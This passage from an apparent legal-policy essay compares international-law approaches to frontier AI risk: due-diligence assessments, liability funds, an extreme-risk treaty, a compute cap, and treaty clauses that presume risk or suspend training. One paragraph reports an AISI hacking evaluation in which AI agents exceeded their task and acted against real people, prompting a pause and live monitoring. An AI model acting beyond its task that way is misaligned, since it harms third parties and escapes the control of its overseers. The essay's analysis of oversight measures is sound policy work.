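Brunnée considers proceduralisation a strength. She thinks the standard of due diligence links procedure and substance so closely that together they produce adaptable, stringent and "remarkably concrete" requirements. If she is right, a state cannot treat an assessment as a formality, because the findings help determine what it must do next.

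Adaptability is especially valuable for AI. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at a fixed cap would produce a model that takes 27 times as much computing power to train today. To offset this, states would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research as well. A duty to assess each new model would remain relevant without such changes.

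But Brunnée is writing about climate change, where governments have agreed on a temperature goal and scientists can estimate the cuts in emissions needed to reach it. Governments have not agreed on an acceptable level of risk for AI, and experts disagree widely about how great the risk is. An assessor can therefore describe a danger without being able to say when A should stop. This makes the critics' objection stronger for AI than for climate change. Agreement on an acceptable level of risk would answer part of the objection, even without a cap on computing power.

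### What four proposals add to procedure

None of the four proposals in the table relies on assessment and consultation alone.

| | Druzin and colleagues | Tran | Stauffacher | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it adds | A duty to regulate and supervise developers | Compensation without proof of fault | Binding rules for extreme risks only | A ban on large training runs |
| When it applies | Before harm | After harm | Before harm | Before training |
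| Does it cap training? | No, it leaves the form of regulation open | No | Not in itself | Yes |
| Main difficulty | Uncertain law and limited access to courts | Money cannot repair every harm | The duties are not yet defined | Lack of political will |

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI. They rely on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a grave threat does not justify delaying action. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights requires governments to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. If these standards apply to frontier AI, A would have to set up a system for controlling developers, not just publish a study.

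Under this approach, several human rights bodies can hear complaints without a new treaty. But the United States has not accepted individual complaints under the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, and China has not ratified it. The court's earlier cases concerned dangers such as a rubbish tip or a reservoir near people's homes, which are much easier to assess than a model that does not yet exist. A government could also license every model its companies wanted to train, because the article does not specify when a regulator should refuse.

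*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines what happens after harm crosses a border. It covers strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault, as well as rules that channel all claims to a single party and funds that share the cost among companies or states. In the nuclear industry, claims go to the reactor's operator, and European treaties require three layers of cover, with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

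Under such a scheme, B would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to connect the attack to the model. The prospect of paying might also make developers more careful. But the nuclear layers add up to €1.5 billion, which would cover little of the losses from a pandemic. It is also unclear who should pay when one company trains a model and a small firm in another country adapts it. If governments backed the fund, taxpayers could cover losses while companies kept the profits. Tran proposes no specific institution and expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement difficult.

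The ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva proposes a treaty modelled on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which imposed shared standards only on banks whose failure could endanger the whole system. The foundation's paper, *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), confines the binding rules to loss of control over AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. The rules would cover only models that were trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 computing operations and also show abilities well beyond those of earlier models. In return, poorer countries would get help using AI, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology.

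Rivals might accept such a treaty more readily, because it leaves most AI policy to each state and applies the same test to American and Chinese models. But the paper defines which risks and models the treaty would cover, not what states or developers would have to do about them, so the binding core could be a duty to assess, a ban or something in between. The test of ability also raises a problem, because a company can demonstrate what a model can do only after at least some training. A duty to assess the model before training would have to rely on computing power or forecasts.

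The draft by Scher and colleagues is by far the strictest. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth or less of the level at which Stauffacher's binding rules begin. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much computation as that limit would allow. The draft would also restrict research that could make small training runs more powerful. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) earlier proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing partly on the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons.

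A cap of this kind is the strictest of the four proposals and would restrain training most directly. A could not escape it by completing an assessment. It would also give up some benefits of AI and require governments to keep track of chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks and accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They therefore suggest introducing it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which are largely procedural duties.

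### Clauses that attach a consequence to a missing assessment

States that reject a cap could still agree in advance on what follows if one of them skips an assessment. If A let a company train a model above an agreed size without assessing it, one possible clause would require any tribunal to presume that the model posed a risk of significant harm, unless A proved otherwise. B would need to prove only that the training took place, that the model exceeded the agreed size and that A had made no assessment. The difficulty of seeing inside a model would then count against A, which is better placed to examine it.

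Another clause could suspend the activity automatically, as in the option based on the Basel Convention. The company would have to stop using the model until A had completed the assessment.

The two clauses would work best together. In the illustrative example, A had a 50 per cent chance of being caught. Suppose the presumption raises this to 90 per cent, because B no longer has to prove the risk. If A faces only a declaration, the expected cost is still just $0.9 billion, against a gain of $6 billion from skipping the assessment. If A also faces a six-month suspension, the expected cost is $6.3 billion, slightly more than the gain. Without the presumption, the expected cost with the suspension was $3.5 billion.

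AISI has used a conditional pause in its own work. During one of its hacking tests, AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It reported the incident in August and was ready to resume most testing by the start of October, so a pause with clear conditions can be fairly short. But AISI paused voluntarily and had no competitor waiting to overtake it.

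A treaty would have to guard against abuse by both sides. A could defeat the presumption with a worthless assessment, so the clause should specify the minimum contents and require an independent assessor. B could try to delay a rival by raising repeated objections, so only a missing or incomplete assessment should trigger the suspension. A general exception for national security would let A exempt the models that worry B most.

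AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. This is a reason to apply both clauses to training and internal use as well as release, although AISI is seeking agreed good practice, not binding requirements.

Neither clause would settle what A may do once the assessment is finished. States could add that the company may resume only if the assessor finds the risk below an agreed level. That would be a substantive limit, and negotiators would have to agree on how much risk one state may impose on another.
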